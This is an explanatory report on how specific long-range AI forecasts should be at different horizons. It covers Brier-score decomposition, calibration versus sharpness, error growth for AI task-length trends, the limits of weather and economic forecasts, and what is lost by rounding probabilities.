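# How specific long-range AI forecasts should be at different horizons

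## What makes a forecast specific, and how forecasts are scored

A long-range forecast of artificial intelligence (AI) is a statement, made years or decades ahead, about what AI systems will be able to do, who will have them or what they will change. Governments, companies and research funders rely on such forecasts when they draft laws, order computer chips or choose which safety problems to work on. Some forecasts are loose, such as the expectation that machines will do most office work within a lifetime, while others are month-by-month scenarios with named companies and dates. Forecasts differ in specificity, meaning how much they rule out, and in horizon, the time between making a forecast and learning the answer. Much of what researchers know about specificity comes from fields outside AI, including weather forecasting, statistics and the psychology of judgment.

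AI policy planners want to know whether AI will take over the work of AI researchers, because progress in the whole field might then speed up. A forecast that AI will "very likely" be doing AI research "soon" is too vague, because nobody in 2030 could show that it was mistaken. Two people who both put the probability at 90% might disagree about everything a planner needs to know, including whether "soon" means two years or twenty.

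An exact version of the same question is whether, by 31 March 2028, one OpenAI system will have finished, without human help, at least 40 of 50 research projects that each took a skilled researcher two to four weeks, as judged by three outside researchers. Outsiders could settle this question, meaning decide its answer under written criteria, and then score everyone who had forecast it. A regulator would know what to prepare for. But someone who correctly foresaw AI taking over research could still score badly because the system arrived in May, belonged to Google, or finished 38 projects, or because nobody paid for the panel. A forecaster could put 3% on the exact question and still be nearly certain that AI will transform research within a few years.

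OpenAI's target lies between these extremes. In autumn 2025 the company set a goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, this meant a system for well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and the company wants a full "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. The 2026 target had an exact date but didn't specify what share of the tasks the system had to complete or who would decide whether it had succeeded. Fortune (2026) reported that in September OpenAI judged the goal met by its own metrics.

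### Five ways to be specific

A forecaster can make a forecast more specific by giving a more exact probability, a narrower range of outcomes or a more exact date, by combining more details, or by defining the assumed conditions more tightly. People often call all of these "precision", but they have quite different effects.

A forecast's range, date and details determine which event it is about, and narrowing any of them makes the forecast more specific. For example, "AI will complete software tasks that take a person between one week and six months" can be narrowed to "between three and five weeks", "during the 2030s" to "in March 2031", and "an AI system will run a research project" to "an OpenAI system will run a biology project before any Chinese system does". Each change rules out some outcomes that would have made the original forecast true, so the probability can only fall or stay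 the same. It falls quickly as details are added. If each of five details has an 80% chance given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all five hold is 0.8^5, or 33%. With ten such details it is 11%.

Stating a probability more precisely does not change the event being forecast. Moving from "unlikely" to "about 10%" to "12%" only commits the forecaster to a more exact degree of belief.

A condition, such as "if the United States requires licences for the largest training runs by 2028", limits the futures in which a forecast applies. Adding one can raise or lower the stated probability, because an event can be more or less likely under the condition than it is overall. If the condition is never met, nobody can score the forecast.

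### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

To measure what is lost by making a forecast more specific, we need a way to score it. Forecasters are calibrated when their stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that things given 70% happen about 70% of the time. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) examined forecasts of rain one day ahead in Niamey, Niger, from July to September 2016. One set came from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, whose system combines 52 simulations of the weather. When the forecast chance of rain was between about 17% and 38%, it rained about 12% of the time. When it was between about 40% and 81%, it rained 48% of the time. The forecasts in the lower range were too high, and the widely spread forecasts in the upper range corresponded to roughly even odds of rain.

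Discrimination, which statisticians often call resolution, means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. Sharpness is how concentrated a forecast is, for example how narrow its 80% range is. Sharpness can be measured as soon as a forecast is made, but calibration and discrimination can be measured only once outcomes are known.

The most familiar score for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950:

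Brier score = average of (x − y)²

Here x is the stated probability, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect record scores 0, total certainty in the wrong answer every time scores 1, and a forecast of 50% for every event scores 0.25 regardless of the outcomes.

Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their honest probability. Suppose the true chance of an event is p and the forecaster says x. The expected score is p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x², which simplifies to p(1 − p) + (x − p)². The forecaster can't change p(1 − p), and (x − p)² is smallest when x equals p. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. Counting how often someone was on the right side of 50% is not strictly proper, because a forecaster who says 51% gets the same credit as one who says 99%.

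Averaged over many questions, the Brier score splits into three parts. The split has a long history in meteorology, going back to work by Sanders in 1963 and Murphy in 1973:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Uncertainty is the score a forecaster would get by giving the base rate, the overall share of events that happened, for every question. It measures how hard the questions were and does not depend on the forecasts. Miscalibration is how much the score improves when each stated probability is replaced with the share of events that happened among those given that probability. Discrimination is how much better these corrected forecasts score than the base rate.

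Suppose three of ten events happen. Forecaster A says 30% for all ten. Forecaster B says 60% for five events, which include the three that happen, and 0% for the rest. A's score is (3 × 0.7² + 7 × 0.3²) / 10 = 0.21. B's is (3 × 0.4² + 2 × 0.6² + 5 × 0²) / 10 = 0.12. Both are perfectly calibrated, since three of A's ten 30% events happen and three of B's five 60% events do. Only B identifies which events to prepare for. Forecaster C has the same knowledge as B but overstates it, saying 100% where B says 60%.

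| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 30% for all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| B: 60% for five, 0% for five | 0 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| C: 100% for five, 0% for five | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.20 |

C sorts the events exactly as well as B, and overconfidence eats up nearly all of the benefit.

The uncertainty term is easy to forget when comparing track records. A Brier score of 0.05 can be poor even though it looks much better than another forecaster's 0.12. If only 2% of the events in question happened, someone who said 2% every time would have scored 0.0196, which is better because lower scores are better. Questions about dramatic changes in AI within a few months often involve events that rarely happen.

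Calibration is also harder to measure than its definition suggests. When forecasters use many different probabilities, an analyst has to group them, say into 10% to 20%, 20% to 30% and so on. Dimitriadis and colleagues found that, for another set of Niamey forecasts covering 86 days, using nine, ten or eleven groups gave drastically different pictures of calibration. They propose an algorithm that chooses the groups by merging neighbouring forecasts whenever a higher stated probability went with a lower observed frequency. Few people have made 86 long-range AI forecasts that have since been settled, so a claim that someone is "well calibrated" about distant AI developments will usually rest on little evidence.

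### Why calibration alone is cheap

Forecaster A needed no insight, because anyone who knows the base rate can be calibrated by quoting it for every question. Similarly, a forecaster whose 90% ranges miss too often can widen them until nine in ten contain the truth, without learning anything about the subject.

Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, found a case where improving calibration made the predictions much worse. Gupta and Ramdas had adjusted the probabilities that several AI systems gave when sorting photographs into categories. Their method, histogram binning, groups similar probabilities and replaces them with the observed frequency of the group. They judged the results only by calibration error and reported a large improvement. Resin applied the three-part split to the same predictions. On a collection with 100 categories, the adjustment cut average miscalibration to less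 than a tenth of its previous level, but it also removed about four fifths of the discrimination, more than doubled the Brier score and lowered the share of correctly labelled pictures from 77.5% to 48.3%.

Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, made the same point about ranges with a simulation. In each of 10,000 rounds, the computer drew a number, the "current state", from a bell curve centred on zero, then drew the outcome from a second bell curve centred on that state. An "ideal" forecaster saw the state each time and centred the forecast on it. A "climatological" forecaster ignored the state and gave the long-run distribution every time, which is equivalent to quoting the base rate. The ideal forecaster's 90% ranges contained the outcome 90.0% of the time and the climatological forecaster's 90.7%, so that test didn't distinguish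 them. But the ideal forecaster's ranges were narrower, with an average width of 3.29 compared with 4.65.

Gneiting and colleagues concluded from this that a forecaster should be as sharp as possible while staying calibrated. Calibration comes first, so a narrow range that misses too often gets no credit for being narrow. They also recommended scores that measure both qualities in one number. One of these, the continuous ranked probability score, amounts to working out the Brier score for every possible threshold ("will it exceed 10?", "will it exceed 11?") and adding up the results. The ideal forecaster scored 0.56 and the climatological one 0.78.

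The same paper shows a weakness in this rule. Another simulated forecaster, based on an example by the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, assigned each round at random to one of three students. One always aimed too high, another aimed too low, and the third gave ranges that were too wide. Every forecast was faulty, yet 89.5% of the 90% ranges contained the outcome because errors in opposite directions cancelled. Gneiting and colleagues even constructed forecasts that pass the usual calibration check and are sharper than the ideal ones, so good calibration on average doesn't guarantee that the individual forecasts are sound. Someone who expects AI capabilities too early and AI regulation too late could look calibrated across all AI questions, so it's worth checking calibration separately by subject where there are enough questions.

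### How people trade accuracy for informativeness

The psychologist Ilan Yaniv and the statistician Dean Foster studied what people want from a range. In *Judgement, Graininess and Categories* (1990), they pointed out that a forecast of US inflation between 1% and 55% would very probably come true but would seem empty to anyone who heard it. They asked participants to imagine being a senator who had put factual questions to two aides. On federal spending on education in 1987, one aide answered $20 to 40 billion and the other $18 to 20 billion. The participants also saw the true figure, $22.5 billion, and said which aide they would rather consult in future. Their choices matched a model in which people weigh how far an estimate misses against how narrow it is.

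Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, followed this with three studies in which participants ranked estimates by preference. In one example, participants who knew that the United Nations had 159 countries in 1987 compared the estimates 140–150 and 50–300. Ninety percent preferred 140–150, although only the wider range contained the correct answer. The model explains this by measuring an error relative to the estimate's width. An estimate of 120–140 misses 159 by about one and a half times its width. An estimate of 130–132 is about as far off but misses by 14 times its width, so listeners may judge it much more harshly.

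In *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997), people told to give ranges they were 95% sure of did not give significantly wider ranges than people asked casually. Three groups answered 42 general-knowledge questions, such as the height of Mount Everest. In the first group, 44 University of Chicago students answered as if a friend had asked in conversation, by picking a scale (a century, a decade, a single year) and marking one interval on it. Their intervals contained the truth 55% of the time. The 43 people told to be 95% sure gave ranges that contained the truth 43% of the time. The remaining 44 people gave a best guess plus or minus an expected error, and their ranges contained the truth 45% of the time.

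Yaniv and Foster then calculated the factor by which each person in the 95% group would have had to widen every range to be right 95% of the time. The lowest factor was 5 and the median was 17. In their example, a judge estimates the US population at 200 to 260 million. If that range were made 17 times as wide around the same midpoint, it would start below zero.

These narrow ranges are still informative. People gave wider ranges where they knew less, and the width of a person's range correlated with the size of the error at between 0.71 and 0.82 on average. The typical error was about as large as the range. Yaniv and Foster therefore suggest reading an intuitive range as a signal of the likely size of the error, not as limits that almost certainly contain the truth. The participants answered trivia questions with known answers, which is a different task from forecasting AI. Expertise may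 not prevent overly narrow ranges, though. In one study Yaniv and Foster cite, business managers' 90% ranges for quantities in their own industries contained the true value only 38% to 58% of the time.

Listeners reward an informative estimate as soon as they hear it, but they can reward an accurate one only once the outcome is known. For a forecast about AI in 2045, the reward for accuracy may come after the forecaster has retired, or not at all.

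Later experiments showed that the choice of precision is partly deliberate. Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer (2002), in *Strategic Regulation of Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, proposed that people give the most precise answer that meets some minimum level of confidence. A witness unsure of "5:17" might try "between 5:00 and 5:30", then "late afternoon". They cite an earlier study in which people recalled a filmed robbery 40 days after seeing it. About 90% of what they said was correct, the same as immediately after the film, because their accounts had become vaguer. This adjustment is sensible, and forecasters need a similar one because people can foresee less detail further into the future.

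People are worse at matching the precision of their answers to their confidence when they know little. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that people with poor knowledge of a question often gave answers more precise than their own confidence justified, because an answer broad enough to be safe would have been almost uninformative. Being allowed to answer "don't know" let them avoid this. Forecasters asked for the year in which AI will surpass all human experts are in much the same position, and many surveys don't offer them that option.

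Incentives can make forecasters' ranges wider or narrower. *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, notes that people widen their ranges when they are paid for ranges that contain the truth, while paying for narrow ranges raises the question of how much to pay. A proper score for the whole distribution, like the one Gneiting and colleagues used, removes the need to choose that amount by hand.

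### Narrow claims and exact probabilities

All of these experiments involve a trade-off between how narrow a claim is and how confident a person can be in it. Given what a person knows, a five-year range must have a lower probability than a thirty-year range that contains it, unless the extra years have zero probability. Saying 12% instead of "about 10%" involves no such trade-off, because the event is the same. By the formula for the expected Brier score, a person who believes 12% and says 10% gets a slightly worse expected score and gains nothing. The extra digits don't make the claim any bolder, and whether they carry real information depends on the forecaster's skill.

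*Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* gives the example of someone who guesses, off the top of their head, that there is a 12% chance of the United Nations declaring a famine in South Sudan this year. Listeners may think the speaker is sure of "12%" to the nearest percentage point, so the speaker feels pressure to say "10%" or "pretty unlikely" instead. The essay proposes keeping the number and adding how resilient it is, meaning how far the forecaster expects it to move with more evidence or thought. By that standard, "a 62% chance, which a week's research could easily shift by 20 points, that AI will do most AI research at some time before 2045" is a modest forecast. "AI will almost certainly do most AI research by March 2031" is far riskier, even though it contains no exact probability.

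## Why less detail can be predicted as the horizon grows

An honest forecast needs a wider range the further ahead it reaches. For a quantity that grows, such as the world's supply of computing power, errors build up in two ways.

The forecaster may have the growth rate wrong. Someone who expects two doublings a year when the true rate is 1.8 makes the same mistake every year, so the error after ten years is ten times the error after one. Shocks, such as a sudden breakthrough or a chip shortage, also push some years above or below the trend. They partly cancel, so their combined effect grows only with the square root of time. It is typically twice as large after four years as after one, and three times as large after nine.

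### The spread formula

Growth multiplies a quantity, and logarithms turn that multiplication into addition. With logarithms to base 2, one unit is one doubling. After h years, the spread (standard deviation) of the logarithm is:

spread = √(s_g²h² + s²h)

Here s_g is the uncertainty about the yearly growth rate and s is the typical size of one year's shock. Both are squared because independent errors combine by adding their squares. The shock term is larger until h = s²/s_g², and the rate term is larger after that.

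Suppose a forecaster expects about 2.5 doublings a year, give or take 0.8, with yearly shocks of about one doubling. The table shows the spread in doublings and how far off a typical error would put the quantity itself.

| Horizon | Shocks alone | Growth rate alone | Combined | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | factor of 1.5 |
| 1 year | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.3 | factor of 2.4 |
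| 5 years | 2.2 | 4.0 | 4.6 | factor of 24 |
| 10 years | 3.2 | 8.0 | 8.6 | factor of 390 |

For about the first year and a half, shocks cause more of the uncertainty than not knowing the rate does. By year ten, not knowing the rate causes nearly all of it, and a forecast to within 20% would be far too precise.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested this pattern on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polyester fibre and beer. For each past year in the data, they estimated the trend from only the five latest yearly changes and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. The squared errors of these 6,391 forecasts grew roughly in proportion to h + h²/m, where m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. This matches the spread formula, because a rate estimated from m years has an uncertainty of s/√m. The error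 in the rate overtakes the shocks when the horizon exceeds m, so after five years with five years of history and after 16 years with 16. Longer histories reduced the errors.

The simplest version of the formula assumes that shocks are independent, which made its predicted squared errors too small by about half. One good year tended to follow another, so shocks cancelled less than independent ones would. For example, the price of solar panels had fallen by about 10% a year, and Farmer and Lafond put the chance of a higher price in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%. With independent shocks, the same data would give about 1%.

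They also found that technologies that improved faster had larger shocks. The typical yearly shock was about three quarters of the yearly rate of improvement, plus a small constant. AI is improving much faster than most of the 53 technologies, so its shocks are probably large too.

### Forecasting a level or a date

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task that an AI can complete at a stated success rate, counted in the time a skilled human would need. This report calls that measure task length, and METR calls it the "time horizon". In March 2025 the best model's task length at 50% success was about one hour, and METR estimated that task length had been doubling every 7 months. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. These rates are 1.7 and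 3.3 doublings a year, roughly the range in the example above.

| Doubling time | Task length after 1 year | After 5 years | Time to reach 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 hours | 380 hours | 70 months (January 2031) |
| 3.6 months | 10 hours | 104,000 hours | 36 months (March 2028) |

After one year the two forecasts differ by a factor of three. After five years they differ by a factor of more than 270, with one predicting tasks of 380 hours and the other 104,000 hours. At 40 hours a week, that is about nine and a half weeks of work compared with some 50 years. Someone who is unsure which doubling time will hold can therefore say almost nothing useful about task length in March 2030. They can still usefully predict when task length will reach 1,000 hours, because the two forecasts give dates within about three years of each other, and a regulator could plan for 2028 to 2031.

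The date is easier to predict than the level because growth is so fast. An error in the date is roughly the error in doublings divided by the number of doublings per year, so at 3.3 doublings a year, being wrong by three doublings shifts the date by only about 11 months. For slow-growing quantities, the level is easier to predict. If something grows by either 1% or 2% a year, its level after five years will be about 5% or 10% higher, but it could take eighteen years or nine to grow by 20%. It is therefore generally better to ask about dates for fast-growing quantities and levels for slow-growing ones.

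A date question also needs an answer, such as "not before 2040", for the case where progress stalls and AI never reaches the threshold.

Dates are also less sensitive to errors in measuring the present level. The spread formula starts from a known value, but nobody knows current task lengths exactly. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that METR's early 2026 estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would shift the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings,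 which would move a forecast date by a little over four months at the faster rate.

Gaps are larger when people measure different things. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolated benchmark results with task lengths that OpenAI and Google measured in their own work. At 80% success, the benchmark task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if both measures doubled every 3.6 months, OpenAI's would reach the same threshold about 18 months later. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal figure grew more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October 2026. If that continues, the gap between the dates will widen, so a question about when AI will reach a threshold is only useful if it states whose measure counts.

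The growth rate has been changing. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. Using more history improved forecasts in Farmer and Lafond's data, but when growth is speeding up, older data can bias the estimate towards an outdated rate. The rate is also more uncertain than the length of the record would suggest.

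Equal multiples of task length may not be equal amounts of progress, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty for AI rose steadily with the time a task takes humans, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Within that range, models could gain a lot of task length from a small gain in ability, so a doubling time measured there is a poor guide to later progress.

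By November 2026, 20 months into the example, a 7-month doubling time gives about 7 hours and a 3.6-month doubling time gives about 47 hours. Kinniment and colleagues found that public models had reached up to 27 hours, though on a new and harder set of tasks.

### Whether something will happen by a given year

Many AI questions concern events that either happen or don't, such as a major accident or a treaty. There may be no trend to extrapolate, only a yearly chance that the event happens. If that chance is p every year, the chance that the event happens within h years is 1 − (1 − p)^h. The table compares a forecaster who believes the yearly chance is 1% with one who believes it is 5%.

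| Horizon | Yearly chance of 1% | Yearly chance of 5% | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1% | 5% | 4 |
| 10 years | 10% | 40% | 31 |
| 25 years | 22% | 72% | 50 |
| 40 years | 33% | 87% | 54 |
| 100 years | 63% | 99% | 36 |

A disagreement that hardly matters over one year becomes a disagreement about whether the event is unlikely or probable within 25 years. Suppose the 1% forecaster is right. The 5% forecaster's expected Brier score is then worse by only 0.0016 on a one-year question, a difference too small to detect in any realistic track record. On the 25-year question it is worse by 0.25, but the score won't be known until 25 years have passed.

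One person who is unsure whether the yearly rate is 1% or 5% faces the same problem. If both rates seem equally likely, the chance over 25 years is the average of 22% and 72%, or 47%. Averaging the rates first, to a steady 3% a year, gives 53%. That is too high because, if the rate is 5%, the event will often have happened early, and it can't happen twice. The person's forecast should be close to even odds, and more careful calculation won't change that unless they learn something about the yearly rate.

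Asking for a date works well for task length because a fast trend narrows the range of likely dates, but it doesn't help with an event that has no trend. If the event has a steady 5% chance of happening each year, it has even odds of happening within about 14 years. If the chance is 1%, that takes about 69 years. At long horizons, the gap in the table also eventually narrows, because both forecasters become nearly certain that the event will happen at some point. Asking whether it will ever happen then distinguishes them as poorly as asking whether it will happen next year.

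### How weather forecasters reduce detail

Weather forecasters use less detail at longer horizons. They usually issue daily temperature forecasts to the public for up to about seven days ahead and use them internally for up to about ten. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) issues week-by-week forecasts up to 46 days ahead, according to its *Fact sheet*. Its seasonal forecasts, mainly for up to seven months ahead, cover averages over one to three months. Only one type extends to 13 months, and it covers a single slowly changing quantity, the sea-surface temperature in the El Niño region of the equatorial Pacific.

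The possible answers also get coarser. Beyond ten days, ECMWF generally forecasts how conditions are likely to differ from normal. The charts described in its *Long-range forecasts* give the probabilities of above-normal, normal and below-normal conditions. In 2007, ECMWF added a summary map to its seasonal forecasts that uses terciles, which divide the historical record into thirds. A forecaster with no information would give each category a one-in-three chance. A 50% forecast of "warmer than normal" is modest, but a farmer or an energy company can still use it.

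Averaging helps because it reduces noise while leaving slow influences in place. Suppose a warm ocean raises a region's temperature by 1°C all season, while day-to-day weather moves it by about 4°C either way. On a single day, the ocean's influence is a quarter the size of the noise. If each day's swing were independent, averaging over 90 days would shrink the noise to about 0.4°C, less than half the ocean's influence. Real weather patterns last several days, so averaging reduces the noise by less than this, but by enough to make seasonal forecasting possible.

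The ocean, ice and parts of the land change more slowly than the air, so their present state contains information about the coming months. In north-eastern Brazil, for example, ECMWF notes that rainfall from March to May varies with earlier surface temperatures in the tropical Pacific and Atlantic.

### How far ahead economic forecasts are informative

Economists have measured the horizon beyond which a forecast is no better than the historical average. *How Far Can Forecasting Models Forecast?* (Galbraith and Tkacz, 2007) defines a forecast's "content" as the percentage by which its mean squared error is lower than that of always forecasting the historical average. This is much like comparing a Brier score with the score for always giving the base rate. Galbraith and Tkacz fitted standard statistical models to US and Canadian data from 1969 to 2004, using earlier data to forecast later data,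 and checked how far ahead the content stayed above 10%, 5% and 2%.

At the 5% level, forecasts of growth in real gross domestic product (GDP) had useful content for just one quarter in both countries, and forecasts of US industrial production for one month. US three-month real interest rates remained predictable for 28 months, and inflation in both countries for at least 36 months, the longest horizon tested. A slow-moving quantity stays predictable for longer because departures from its average take longer to fade. If half of a departure remains after each period, the content of the best forecast is 25% after one period, 6% after two and under 2% after three. If 95% remains, the content is 90% after one period and stays above 5% for 29 periods.

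Philip Tetlock relied on the same property when he chose slow-moving political variables for a study of long-range forecasts. In AI, forecasters can probably predict the number of advanced chip factories much further ahead than which company will lead a particular benchmark, because the factories take years to build.

Economists often forecast beyond these limits. Galbraith and Tkacz looked at about 80 published studies, and the typical study of US GDP forecast eight quarters ahead, while the longest forecast 40. They don't treat this as an error in itself, since people sometimes need a number. But past the limit the best available number is the historical average, and they suggest that forecasters say so.

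Breitung and Knüppel (2021), in *How far can we forecast?*, developed statistical tests for finding how far ahead forecasts are informative. One test compares the squared errors of the forecasts with the variance of the outcomes, and another checks whether forecasts and outcomes move together. They start with the shortest horizon and go one step further at a time until the forecasts stop being informative. *The trouble with predictions* (2018), their summary for the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, gives results for averages of professional forecasts for the euro area and the G7 group of large economies. GDP forecasts were informative for about two quarters and consumer price forecasts for about three.

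Breitung and Knüppel's limit for inflation is far below the 36 months that Galbraith and Tkacz found. The historical average each team used probably explains much of the difference. Galbraith and Tkacz's data include the high inflation of the 1970s, and they warn that a shift in the average makes a series look more persistent than it is. A forecast that inflation will stay near last year's level easily beats an average of two very different eras. Breitung and Knüppel's data begin in 1995, after inflation had settled down. Claims that AI progress is "predictable" need the same scrutiny, because almost any forecast of improvement will beat the average of a period that includes much weaker systems. A fairer test is whether the forecast beats a simple continuation of the trend.

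How a quantity is defined can also make a forecast look better than it is. The study measured GDP growth from one quarter to the next, but consumer price inflation against the same quarter a year earlier. A yearly rate is roughly the sum of four quarterly rates, and a forecaster may already know three of them. Breitung and Knüppel calculate that if forecasts of a yearly rate are informative for three quarters, forecasts of the quarterly rate are informative only for the current quarter. Similarly, a question asked in November about AI companies' total revenue for the year is mostly about revenue they have already earned.

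### What breaks the formula

The spread formula assumes that the growth rate is unknown but stable. AI could break this assumption by speeding up AI research. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) describes METR's review of progress at Anthropic. METR judged that in October 2026 Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 times or three times as fast would not have surprised it. It estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI might account for about 80% of the acceleration.

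Even mild feedback makes long-range forecasts of levels useless. Suppose each doubling of task length takes 10% less time than the one before, starting from one hour and a 3.6-month doubling. Task length then reaches 1,000 hours after about 23 months, compared with 36 at a constant rate, so the date moves by only about a year. But the forecast task length at month 35 rises from about 850 hours to 17 billion. At 36 months the calculation has no finite answer, because infinitely many doublings fit into that time. Real progress would run into a limit before then, such as the supply of chips or the time experiments take, but nobody knows at what task length.

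How strong the feedback will be is disputed. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on METR's review, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. But Epoch AI, a research group, found that the measures showing acceleration were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers and companies can train models on the results. Progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. METR also cautioned that its result might not apply to broader and less well-defined work. A forecaster could therefore expect feedback to shorten the time to a coding milestone but be much less sure about a milestone in management or law.

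A deliberate slowdown, whether imposed by governments or chosen by the companies, would have the opposite effect. If a two-year pause began before task length reached 1,000 hours, and task length then went back to doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach about 1,000 hours in March 2030 instead of March 2028. Without the pause, it would be 104,000 hours by March 2030.

Unlike an ordinary shock, a pause would come from a decision, and rapid progress might make that decision more likely, so past fluctuations are a poor guide to it. The possibility of a pause also gives the forecast two peaks. A forecaster who thinks a two-year pause is about as likely as none should expect the threshold around early 2028 or early 2030, with early 2029 the least likely date between them. A single range from 2028 to 2030 hides this.

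Central bank staff in the euro area publish economic projections up to three years ahead that assume a particular path for interest rates. In their Bundesbank summary, Breitung and Knüppel suggest treating the longer-horizon projections less as forecasts and more as scenarios that show how the parts of the economy affect each other. A ten-year extrapolation of AI progress usually contains a similar assumption about policy, that no government will intervene, even when its author never states it.

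## How finely to state probabilities, ranges and dates

Someone who thinks there is a 62% chance that AI will do most AI research by 2045 could report this as "likely", "60%", "62%", or the year by which the chance reaches 50%. Each format conveys a different amount of what the person knows, and the way a question is asked can also change the answer. Researchers have thoroughly tested rounding for forecasts a few months ahead, but they know much less about ranges and dates, especially at long horizons.

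### What rounding a probability costs

Intelligence analysts often prefer phrases such as "we judge that" or "very likely" to numbers, because giving a number seems to imply that they know more than they do. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) tested this view on 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, which recruited volunteers for forecasting tournaments between 2011 and 2015. The forecasts came from 1,832 people and covered 380 questions. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, set the questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

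The volunteers answered in percentages, so the researchers could calculate how much accuracy they would have lost by using words. They replaced each percentage with the midpoint of the range covered by the matching phrase. "We judge that" only separates likely from unlikely, so every forecast became 25% or 75%. Low, moderate and high confidence became about 17%, 50% and 83%. One set of official US guidelines divides the scale into seven equal levels, and another, from 2015, uses seven unequal levels that are narrow near 0% and 100%. For each question, the researchers calculated the percentage by which rounding worsened a group's Brier score, then averaged those percentages across questions.

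| | All forecasters | Untrained individuals | Trained teams | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score before rounding | 0.153 | 0.189 | 0.136 | 0.093 |
| Loss with two levels | 31.4% | 15.0% | 48.6% | 562.0% |
| Loss with three levels | 11.8% | 5.9% | 17.8% | 236.1% |
| Loss with seven equal levels | 1.9% | 0.5% | 3.3% | 40.4% |
| Loss with seven unequal levels | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 6.1% |

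The superforecasters were the 2% of participants with the best results each year. Rounding reduced their accuracy the most because their numbers contained the most information.

Two levels are much worse than seven because doubling the width of the levels quadruples the average Brier score penalty from rounding. Rounding a well-calibrated forecast from p to x adds (x − p)² to its expected score. If forecasts are spread evenly across a level of width w, rounding them to its midpoint adds w²/12 on average. This is 0.021 with two levels, 0.009 with three and 0.0017 with seven. Rounding to the nearest five percentage points adds only 0.0002.

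The 562% average is correct, but it must come largely from questions on which superforecasters had tiny scores. A typical score of 0.093 couldn't have worsened by that much, because it would have reached 0.62, and a forecast of 25% or 75% never scores worse than 0.5625. If superforecasters gave 2% to an event that didn't happen, for example, they scored 0.0004. Rounding that forecast to 25% raises the score to 0.0625, which is 156 times as large, although the absolute loss is only 0.06. On the median question, which gives a fairer picture, rounding to two levels still made superforecasters' scores 142% worse, compared with 22% for all forecasters.

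The 2015 guidelines did better than seven equal levels because they put the finer steps where forecasts were most certain. A five-point error adds the same amount to the expected Brier score at 3% as at 50%. But 19% of the forecasts were exactly 0% or 100%, and forecasters who are nearly always right at the extremes have tiny scores there, so any loss is large by comparison. By contrast, Friedman and colleagues found that replacing every forecast from 43% to 56% with 50% worsened superforecasters' scores by less than 2% on average.

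Rounding sometimes helped ordinary forecasters. Rounding everything below about 14% to the midpoint of 7% improved the score for all forecasters by 0.5% on the median question, but worsened it by 3.4% on average. The logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes far more heavily, improved by 7.5% at the median and 1.1% on average. Rounding probably helped because forecasters were overconfident. If someone gives 1% to events that happen 6% of the time, changing every 1% to 7% improves their accuracy. Rounding made superforecasters' scores in the same range much worse, so their small probabilities were worth keeping.

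### How many levels forecasters can use

For each question, Friedman and colleagues also looked for the smallest number of probability levels to which forecasts could be rounded without a statistically detectable loss of accuracy. Across 375 questions the average was 6.1 levels, and 42% of questions needed more than seven. When they repeated the analysis for each person, the average superforecaster needed 11.3 levels, or steps of about nine percentage points.

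These are minimum estimates. Using fewer levels detectably reduced accuracy, but using more might still have improved it by an amount too small to detect. People who answered more questions needed more levels, perhaps partly because small losses are easier to see in more data.

An hour of training in topics such as base rates and common biases raised the number by about two thirds of a level, and working in a team raised it by around half a level. The project assigned both at random. Education, numeracy and thinking style made no detectable difference among people who were equally accurate. Organisations could therefore get more precise forecasts from the staff they already have.

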